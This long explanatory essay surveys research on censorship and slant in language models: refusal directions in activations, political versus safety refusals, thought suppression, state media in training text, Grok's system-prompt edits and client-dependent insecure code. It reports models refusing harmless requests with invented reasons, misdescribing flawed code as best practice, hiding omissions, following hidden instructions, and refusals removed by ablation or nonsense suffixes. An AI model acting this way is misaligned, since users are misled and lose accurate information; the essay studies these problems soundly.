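Partial answers reduce censorship only if the model discloses that they are partial. When GPT-5 received the firework question, it listed the details it would not provide, explained why and pointed to professional standards, so the user could see what was missing. But the reward doesn't require the model to disclose what it leaves out of a general answer, and an answer without operational detail can look complete. If the safety policy protected a government's reputation, the same formula would favour a fluent summary of 1989 that left out the killings.

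Other developers have tried similar ideas. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported preferring answers that were both within policy and more helpful in training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months earlier. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains models to explain themselves and offer alternatives. Its own method doesn't change whether a model refuses, but tries to make the refusal more useful. Developers also still set firm limits, such as the biology filters on Anthropic's Fable 5.

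### How to measure a refusal inside a model

The effects of training are spread over billions of weights, and no one can find a refusal by reading them. Researchers instead look at the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each of its layers produces for every token as it processes a text. Each list has 4,096 numbers in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Researchers can treat a list as the coordinates of a point, and the points for requests that a model refuses tend to lie in a different region from the points for requests that it answers.

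To find the refusal direction, researchers average the activations for a set of refused requests, do the same for a set of answered ones, and subtract:

r = μ(refused) − μ(answered)

The result, r, is an arrow from the centre of the answered group to the centre of the refused group. To measure a new request x with activations h(x), they calculate how far it lies along that arrow from a reference point m:

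score(x) = (h(x) − m) · r / |r|

Here |r| is the length of the arrow, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A high score means the activations resemble those of refused requests. The reference point can be halfway between the two groups, but Cyberey and Evans use the average for requests where it was unclear whether the model would refuse.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and that four earlier requests gave these values:

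| Request | Activations | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (4, 5) | Refused |
| B | (6, 3) | Refused |
| C | (1, 1) | Answered |
| D | (3, −1) | Answered |

The refused requests average (5, 4) and the answered ones (2, 0), so the difference r is (3, 4) and its length is 5. Dividing r by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). The point halfway between the two averages is (3.5, 2). A new request with activations (5, 3) differs from that point by (1.5, 1) and scores 1.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.7. The refused average scores 2.5 and the answered average −2.5, so the model will probably refuse the new request.

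The score depends only on a request's position along the arrow. A request at (7.5, −1) would score exactly 0, which looks like an even chance of refusal, although it is far from both groups. With thousands of dimensions, a single score leaves out much more.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) found that the refusal signal in a Qwen model was concentrated in the later layers and spread across many of the numbers in each layer, so no single neuron was responsible for refusing.

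### Evidence that the direction controls refusals

A direction could predict refusals without causing them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the first thorough test of causation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They repeated this at several layers and token positions and kept the direction that most affected refusals.

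To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers erased it from the activations while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but now refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. To test whether it was sufficient, they added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models started to refuse. Gemma 7B, which had previously listed the health benefits of yoga, now refused to and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

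The yoga answer suggests that the direction can trigger a refusal, which the model then justifies with an invented reason. If this also happens in ordinary use, a model's explanation for refusing is poor evidence of what caused the refusal.

Arditi and colleagues also measured the refusal direction while changing only the prompt. Some strings of apparent nonsense stop a model from refusing when a user adds them to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced the signal along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. This result comes from one string in one small model, so it is suggestive at most.

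In these experiments, most of the evidence on refusals came from searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses polite evasions, although a second model also checked the answers for harmful content. The experiments did not include the largest commercial models. Because they compared harmful requests with harmless ones, the direction might represent danger rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their work an "existence proof".

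### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to determine whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. They used cases where the model mistakenly refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one, because only one of the two is present in each case.

They read the activations at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the request. At the first point, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, regardless of the model's response. At the second, they grouped by whether the model refused. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused was therefore grouped with the harmless requests at the first point and with the refused ones at the second.

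Grouping alone doesn't prove that the signals have different functions, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which refusing and recognising harm would produce opposite replies. They asked a model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if the request could and "No" otherwise. For a request to bake a cake, the normal reply is "No". Pushing the model's activations in the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

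The two directions also point in very different ways. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a similarity of 0.96. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a similarity of only about 0.1 between the arrows for harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026) also found that the two signals can be separated, and it trains models to link them more closely.

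Over-refusal may therefore have two causes. A model can misjudge a harmless request as dangerous, or it can represent the request correctly and refuse anyway. In the second case, the model already contains the information needed to avoid the mistake. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector that matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify harmful text. But a later paper, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), compared such detectors with the models' own refusals in 15 models and found that the detectors were no better at the same false-alarm rate.

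### More than one refusal direction

Subtracting averages always produces exactly one direction, even if there are others. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used an optimisation method to search for any direction that controls refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions, as long as no amount is negative:

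r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

If the basic directions were north and east, the cone would include every direction between them. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, though the directions in larger cones worked less reliably.

The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues first looked for a refusal direction at right angles to the one computed from averages, but erasing either one weakened the other in later layers, because each layer transforms and mixes what it receives. They then required that erasing one direction not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. Several directions met this condition, and erasing more of them together had a larger effect. This is fairly good evidence that the models have more than one refusal mechanism. However, the search used the same target answers throughout,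 so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

Joad and colleagues started with different reasons for refusing and defined 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these categories were clearly distinct, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

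Pushing the activations along any of these refusal directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The directions mostly changed the style of the refusals. One produced statements that the model isn't human, another produced confused replies, and others produced moral objections or safety warnings. Joad and colleagues explain this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a core of features common to all the categories of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular styles or subjects.

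The effects were similar partly because the steering was so strong. In the main results, Gemma refused at least 93% of harmless requests whichever direction was used, which left little room for the directions to differ, though the paper reports a similar trade-off with weaker steering. Erasing directions revealed bigger differences. Without the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so the common core can't account for every refusal.

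### Do political refusals use the same machinery?

None of the 11 categories is about politics. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared political and safety directions in five open-weight models. The political direction came from comparing 24 questions on subjects sensitive in China with 24 matched questions on other subjects. The safety direction came from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

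In Qwen3-8B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, the two directions were nearly at right angles at every layer. The exception was GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, where the similarity between them was 0.93 in the early layers and fell to about zero in the late ones. But when Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of questions, the early figure dropped to 0.16, so even this exception depended on the choice of prompts. The estimates also depend on sample size. For Yi, an earlier estimate based on eight safety pairs was 0.83, but with 120 pairs it was at most 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, more than the 32 that Joad and colleagues used for each category.

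The right angles are weaker evidence of separate machinery than they seem. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 1/√4096, or 0.016, of zero, so we would expect a value near zero for almost any two unrelated subjects. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles can still affect each other. Finally, Frank's political direction separates questions by subject rather than by how the model responded, and Yi has such a direction even though it refused none of the political questions in English.

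Frank concludes from the Yi result that recognising a political question, which is easy for any model, doesn't by itself lead to a refusal. Training also has to connect the subject to a response, a step Frank calls routing. The route can depend on the language. GLM-Z1-9B, another Zhipu model, gave detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused three of 16 in Chinese, on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers show that it had relevant knowledge in its weights.

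Political refusals also seem to be triggered by the subject of a prompt, and safety refusals by its tone. Chinese models in Frank's tests refused plain factual questions, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square. Phi-4-mini refused only provocative wordings, such as a statement calling Xi Jinping a dictator.

Interventions should give a clearer answer, but Frank's are hard to interpret. When Frank erased the political direction in GLM, DeepSeek and Phi models, the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. In Qwen3-8B the refusals disappeared, but the model replaced Tiananmen with events such as Pearl Harbor, which suggests the direction also carried knowledge of the subject. García-Ferrero and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They changed a larger Qwen model's political refusals, and the model still refused harmful requests.

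Political refusals therefore appear to be at least partly separate from safety refusals. The two may still share their last steps, since refusals in the 11 categories have a core of features in common, but no one has yet tested that core on political questions.

### Thought suppression

The difference between political and safety refusals is visible in the output of DeepSeek's models. R1 showed no reasoning when it refused to discuss Tiananmen, and Cyberey and Evans repeatedly found the same pattern in related models. They call it "thought suppression". The model opens the reasoning section, closes it immediately and goes straight to the answer.

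Cyberey and Evans studied three smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, starting from versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They gave the models 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable. The last column below is calculated from their figures for refusals that skipped the reasoning.

| Model | Requests | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Share of refusals without reasoning |
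| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | Harmful | 7% | 2% | 15% |
| 1.5 billion | Politically sensitive | 25% | 60% | 99% |
| 7 billion | Harmful | 23% | 5% | 19% |
| 7 billion | Politically sensitive | 32% | 75% | 97% |
| 32 billion | Harmful | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 32 billion | Politically sensitive | 44% | 75% | 95% |

These models usually reason before refusing a dangerous request, sometimes mentioning guidelines they should follow, but they almost never reason before refusing a political one. This difference is hard to explain if both kinds of refusal come from the same process. The models also skipped the reasoning for no more than 3% of harmless requests, so the skipping isn't just a general fault.

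The refusal rates themselves deserve less weight. Some of the political questions were in the test set because an earlier Qwen model had refused them, which probably raises the rate for models built on Qwen. The count also relied on matching phrases. Skipped reasoning is easier to measure, because it depends on a single token. Cyberey and Evans calculate

suppression = p(stop) − p(start)

where p(stop) is the probability that the model ends its reasoning at once and p(start) the probability that it begins to reason. The score runs from −1 to 1. They used it to find a direction for thought suppression, in much the same way as for refusal, and this direction tracked the models' behaviour more closely than the refusal direction did.

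It isn't clear how the models learned this pattern. The distilled models were trained on R1's output, so if R1 answered political questions without reasoning, they would have learned to skip the reasoning too. R1 may have learned it from short example answers to political questions. Rewards that also covered the text of its reasoning could also have taught it, because an empty reasoning section can't contain anything forbidden.

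Depending on the model, 33% to 44% of the political requests got an answer with no reasoning and no refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often followed the Chinese government's position and tended to concern challenges to China's sovereignty, while the refusals more often concerned historical events and criticism of leaders.

In tests of four Chinese models, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of political answers in Chinese deflected the request, compared with 2% in English. Some deflections, for example, sent the user to official channels or added so many qualifications that little help remained. Counting refusals by looking for apologies misses these answers, and may miss more of them in Chinese than in English.

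## How can a model slant an answer without refusing?

A slanted answer may leave out a fact that the user needs, as when a Chinese model explained internet censorship in China without mentioning the Great Firewall. It may also state the fact in a euphemism. Qwen called the removal of the foreign minister Qin Gang a normal rotation of officials, so a reader would learn that Qin had left the post but not that anything unusual had happened. Other answers dispute the question, as when a model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist.

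False balance treats an established fact as one opinion among several. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave the figure of about six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, then cast doubt on it by adding that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. Fabrication replaces the truth with something false, as when a model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

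Fabrication is the only form of slant that requires a false statement. A model can omit, soften or dispute a point using only true sentences, so checking each sentence may find nothing wrong. A safe completion that leaves out details without saying so is also an omission, although its purpose may be to prevent harm.

### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies to test whether governments that control the press also influence language models. They started with text that the Chinese state had certainly shaped, including 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

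They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of training text taken from the web. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the state articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

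Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would keep most of the copied wording. The matching documents outnumbered documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to one. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way as they had for the state's, the ratio fell to 12 to one.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The phrases were probably in the models' training data.

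To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on up to 64,000 scripted news articles, another on state-controlled but unscripted Chinese news on similar topics from the same period, and a third on general Chinese web pages that matched neither state source. They then gave all the copies the same English-language training in answering questions. GPT-4o judged whether their answers to 144 prompts about China were more favourable to the government than those of a copy trained on no extra Chinese text.

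All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called the political system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

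The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were, so many small shifts could produce it. The Chinese articles also came late in the model's training, and models tend to retain recent text better. In a commercial model, the same articles would be a small part of a much larger collection. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how far such news has shifted the models that people use.

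The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. If commercial models learned from the same material, their answers should favour the government more in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from, then asked the assistants to pick the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it 53% of the time, close to chance. GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same pattern when a judge model rated the answers. The pattern also appeared in answers to questions that ordinary internet users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

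The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers report this pattern for GPT-5.5, so it isn't limited to the older models in the original studies.

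A comparison of countries can't establish the cause. People may write more kindly about their own country in their own language, regardless of who controls the newspapers. The Llama experiment is partial evidence against this, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese news about similar events. But general web pages also moved the answers towards the government, so state media may not explain the whole gap between languages. The researchers have no evidence that any government set out to influence the models.

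### The user's language and the developer's country

Chinese companies work under Chinese rules and probably train on more Chinese text, so a slant in their models could come from either. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the effect of the prompt's language with that of the model's origin. They used news coverage to choose 30 issues about China, such as the treatment of Uyghurs, and 30 about the United States, such as its approach to gun violence. They framed each issue in three ways and put each framing into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. In two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

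A judge model sorted the answers into five stances, from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate category for refusals. The table covers the issues about China and combines the two favourable stances into one group and the two critical stances into another. Most of the remaining answers were neutral.

| Model | Language | Favourable | Critical | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
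| GPT-4o-mini | English | 11% | 33% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chinese | 31% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | English | 12% | 40% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | Chinese | 22% | 33% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 16% | 34% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | 38% | 15% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | English | 13% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-3 | Chinese | 39% | 11% | 5.3% |

All four models, including the two American ones, wrote more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. Refusals were rare in both languages, so counting them would have missed nearly all of the change. On American issues, the models differed more by origin. DeepSeek-V3 was critical in 19% of its English answers and 30% of its Chinese ones, while GPT-4o-mini was critical in 11% of its English answers and 8% of its Chinese ones.

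To compare the two influences, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answers with stance i in the two sets, and mᵢ is the average of those two shares. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and increases as they diverge. The average was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models.

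The difference between those averages is statistically significant but small, and which factor matters more depends on the subject. Language usually mattered more on issues about China, such as Xi's approach to governance, while the model's origin usually mattered more on American issues, such as US influence in Latin America. Origin covers everything that differs between the developers, including their training text, so these results can't show that Chinese regulation caused the differences between the models.

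### Later training

A developer can also teach slant in later training, by choosing example answers that follow the official account or by rating such answers highly. Outsiders usually can't see either, so they have to look for signs of slant in what the model writes.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, which preserves articles censored in China.

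Twelve requests returned an error or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11% of the total, the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Answers omitted keywords in this way more often when the request was about a particular event than when it was about a general theme, and never when the topic was technology or the environment.

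An answer can mention the topic and still be slanted, so Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the result as the expected answer. On topics about particular events, V3's version used the word "fact" in 58 cases where R1's answer didn't, and "transparency" in 52. On general themes, R1's answers more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

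This is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. R1 and V3 are different models and would choose different words on any subject. Reasoning also tends to restate the question, so keywords there don't show that the model had prepared a fuller answer. None of the 20 uncontroversial topics used for comparison lost all its keywords, but 20 is too few to settle the matter. If the true rate were 11% for those topics too, there would be about a 10% chance (0.89²⁰) of seeing no cases. Because the test used DeepSeek's API, a hidden step between the reasoning and the answer could also have caused the differences.

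R1's weights can produce a similar break between reasoning and answer without DeepSeek's API. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike ran R1 directly and asked it to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused in 45% of cases, often with a one-line apology after planning the software in detail in its reasoning. In thought suppression, by contrast, the reasoning is empty. The user can also see R1's refusal, so the test doesn't prove that slant arises in the same way.

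### Instructions and search results

An operator can edit a system prompt in minutes. In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The instruction appeared in the reasoning Grok displayed when people asked who spread the most misinformation. Musk owned xAI and was then working for Trump's administration. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval. The company reversed the change.

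Despite the instruction, Grok could still answer by naming somebody and citing real sources, and the answer itself needn't reveal that it had ignored a whole class of evidence. Users would have noticed at once if Grok had refused to discuss Musk. In this case the displayed reasoning revealed the instruction, but users of a service that hides the model's reasoning wouldn't have that clue. The discovery shows what the instruction said, but not how many answers it changed.

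System prompts can also add material. In May 2025, another change led Grok to bring up South Africa's racial politics in replies to unrelated questions. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's acknowledgement of this change as an example of direct control by a developer. The change was much easier to notice than the February instruction because users received an opinion they hadn't asked for.

When a service searches the web, the model can summarise every page accurately and still give a slanted answer. The answer depends on which pages the search engine has, how it ranks them and what the model searches for. Writing about training text, Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often publish for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers or try to keep AI companies from using their articles. This imbalance probably affects search too.

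A model's choice of search terms can affect its answer even without an instruction. In July 2025 Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Before answering, Grok searched the social network X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do so and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. Search can also correct slant learned in training by supplying facts that were missing from the training text.

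### Computer code that depends on the client

A model can also give some clients worse code that still looks complete. CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks, changing only the description of the client in the system prompt. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions. Without a description, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

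In one test, R1 wrote code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet. The code exposed secret values and wasn't valid, but R1 described it as following "PayPal's best practices". A user who couldn't read code would have had little reason to doubt that description.

The evidence for the general effect is modest. There were only 250 programs (50 × 5) for each description. If the 19% baseline rests on the same number, the eight-point increase has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The Tibet figure also seems to be the largest increase among the many descriptions tested, and the most extreme of many results is usually partly due to chance. A judge model scored the programs and agreed with a person on 91% of a sample of 85.

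CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment" as a possible cause, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour on others. Political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that association may have affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation.

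Other companies have since reported similar results. In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. According to Luria's summary of the findings in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told it was for the US government. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence didn't fully support the report's stronger claims.

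Luria's article describes a test by Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models. Hirundo asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for different clients and then attacked each finished app. Working attacks are better evidence than a judge model's opinion. Apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor". *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news article about the test, gives the rates as 70% and 59%.

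Hirundo built 190 apps for each of these clients. Even if all of them ran and were counted, the 11-point gap would have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. Hirundo also reports that adding a security instruction didn't help, but that test used only 70 apps per client and compared the American contractor with neutral clients instead of the Chinese contractor. Changing the comparison makes it easier to find a striking result.

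Hirundo has a commercial reason to find the problem, because it promotes a version of the model from which it says it has removed the Communist Party's positions. It reports that the gaps disappeared in that version, which fits a political cause, but the modification could also have changed other things. Luria compares such models to "sleeper agents", but the test can't show that anyone planned the effect. Since three companies found differences in the same direction, some effect seems more likely than not, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

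### The objection that every answer selects and frames

A short answer about any large event must omit nearly everything known about it, and few descriptions of politics are neutral. A critic could therefore argue that people call an answer "slanted" only when they dislike its choice of facts and words. Someone who accepts the Chinese government's account may find "autocracy" as loaded as others find "people's democracy". If so, researchers who try to measure slant are only measuring how far a model departs from their own views.

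A model can slant an answer by leaving out important facts. Researchers can check for this by deciding in advance which facts a competent answer must include. An account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests that omits the killings would then fail, whatever its tone. But researchers need to justify their list of facts, since Chinese officials could write a different one.

A fairer rule is to include a fact if leaving it out would make the reader believe something false. Someone who read only that the Chinese government "took measures to restore order" in 1989 could conclude that nobody died, which is false whatever the reader's politics. The rule works well for documented events, but less well for a question such as whether China's economic model has succeeded, because people disagree about which facts matter. Qiu and colleagues avoid using an outside list of facts by deriving the expected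 answer from R1's own reasoning, but any slant already in that reasoning becomes part of the standard.

A tester can compare like cases without a list, by changing a detail that should make no difference and checking whether the answer changes. This comparison is the main strength of the code studies, despite their small samples, because hardly anyone would argue that a client in Tibet should get less secure software. Changing the language of a political question is nearly as good a test, since the facts of an event are the same in Chinese and English.

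However, this comparison shows only that two answers differ. GPT-4o-mini may be too favourable to China in Chinese, too critical in English, or both. A model that praised the government equally in every language would pass the test. Comparing models can expose some of this consistent slant. Waight and colleagues found that R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts, though this doesn't show which model was closer to the truth. People can also disagree about which cases are alike, since two elections may deserve different descriptions because one was rigged.

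Another reply is that every answer selects what to include, and that this is objectionable only when the basis for the selection is hidden. A reader of the *People's Daily* can know who publishes it and take that into account. If a model repeats the newspaper's claim as its own answer, the reader loses that information, which is why Waight and colleagues compare the process to laundering. If Grok's answer had included a notice that it was ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump, it would still have been incomplete, but the user would have known to look elsewhere.

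Disclosure has limits too. A general warning that answers may be biased applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone judge a particular one. A company can disclose an instruction it wrote or a policy it trained into the model, but not a slant from the training text that nobody has measured. A label also doesn't correct a false claim, such as that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist.

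The objection is right that every answer involves selection, but that doesn't make all selections equally good. If changing only the language or the client changes the answer, something other than the facts is influencing it, and the documentary record can sometimes show which version misleads. The objection is strongest for tone and emphasis, where the record may not settle which version misleads. Researchers who call such an answer slanted should say what they are comparing it with.

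## What do users notice?

A researcher can look for slant by comparing a model's responses to the same request in two languages or for two different clients, but an ordinary user asks once and has only that answer to judge by. Whether the user notices that something is missing depends first on what the service displays.

### What reaches the screen

External filters can leave obvious traces. Anyone who saw DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen remove a half-written answer would know that the service was withholding something. In milder cases, Ablove and colleagues saw Qwen and Baidu-Chat leave the whole answer on the screen and only add a warning or a suggestion to change the subject. Users then learn from the added message which subjects worry the company.

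Input blocks are harder to recognise. DeepSeek's came without a warning or pop-up, so Ablove and colleagues had to read the network traffic to distinguish them from output blocks and the model's own refusals. Doubao sometimes sent "Completed thinking" before its standard apology, even though the filter had stopped the question before the model could write anything. A user who mistakes such a message for the model's refusal won't suspect that the model might answer if run without the company's filter.

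Some filter messages misstate the cause. Qwen's "issue connecting" message sounds like a technical fault, though the content warning beside it gives the real reason. But a visible failure attracts attention. When ChatGPT broke off at the name David Mayer, users publicised the error and OpenAI removed the block within days.

With a trained refusal, users can see that the model won't answer, but the reason it gives may be made up, as in Gemma's warning about the dangers of yoga.

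A false claim of ignorance is probably the most misleading reason a model can give for refusing. Suppose a model could describe the killings of 1989 in English but answered a Chinese question about them with "I have no information about that." Someone who asked only in Chinese couldn't tell that this was false and might conclude that there was nothing to find. They would be less likely to conclude that if the model had said "I'm not allowed to discuss that."

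A slanted answer looks like any other answer. To notice the slant, a reader has to know something about the subject already, recognise the official phrases or check another source.

### Experiments on noticing slant

Most of the experiments on whether people notice slant concern one-sided opinions rather than missing facts. An early example is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. It had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, and 86% of the complete sentences it suggested took the intended side.

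Few users objected to the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of participants whose view the assistant supported disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. More than half of the second group still agreed. The wording makes this a rough measure, since a person can find a one-sided suggestion reasonable. The study also relied on participants to recall their earlier opinions after the task.

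The difference between 10% and 30% still suggests that people notice one-sidedness mainly when it goes against them. Someone who has never heard of the killings in 1989 has no opinion for the official account to contradict, so we should expect even fewer people to notice that kind of slant.

The assistant also influenced participants' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the favourable version said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On the full scale of answers, the favourable version moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical version by 0.19, both small effects. Most participants didn't believe the assistant had affected their argument.

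Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the information in the arguments can't explain the whole shift.

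The second experiment fixed a weakness in the 2023 design by measuring opinions weeks before the task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while those without one didn't move. Again, most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced.

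People are more used to meeting opinions in conversation than in text a writing assistant adds to their own. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied conversations with chatbots in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The liberal version, for example, had a hidden instruction to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" without using words that would give this away. Participants asked their chatbot about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In a separate task, they played a mayor dividing spare money between four public services and asked the chatbot for advice.

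Many participants moved towards the chatbot's politics even when they belonged to the opposing party. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version gave education 5 points more and public safety 6.6 points less.

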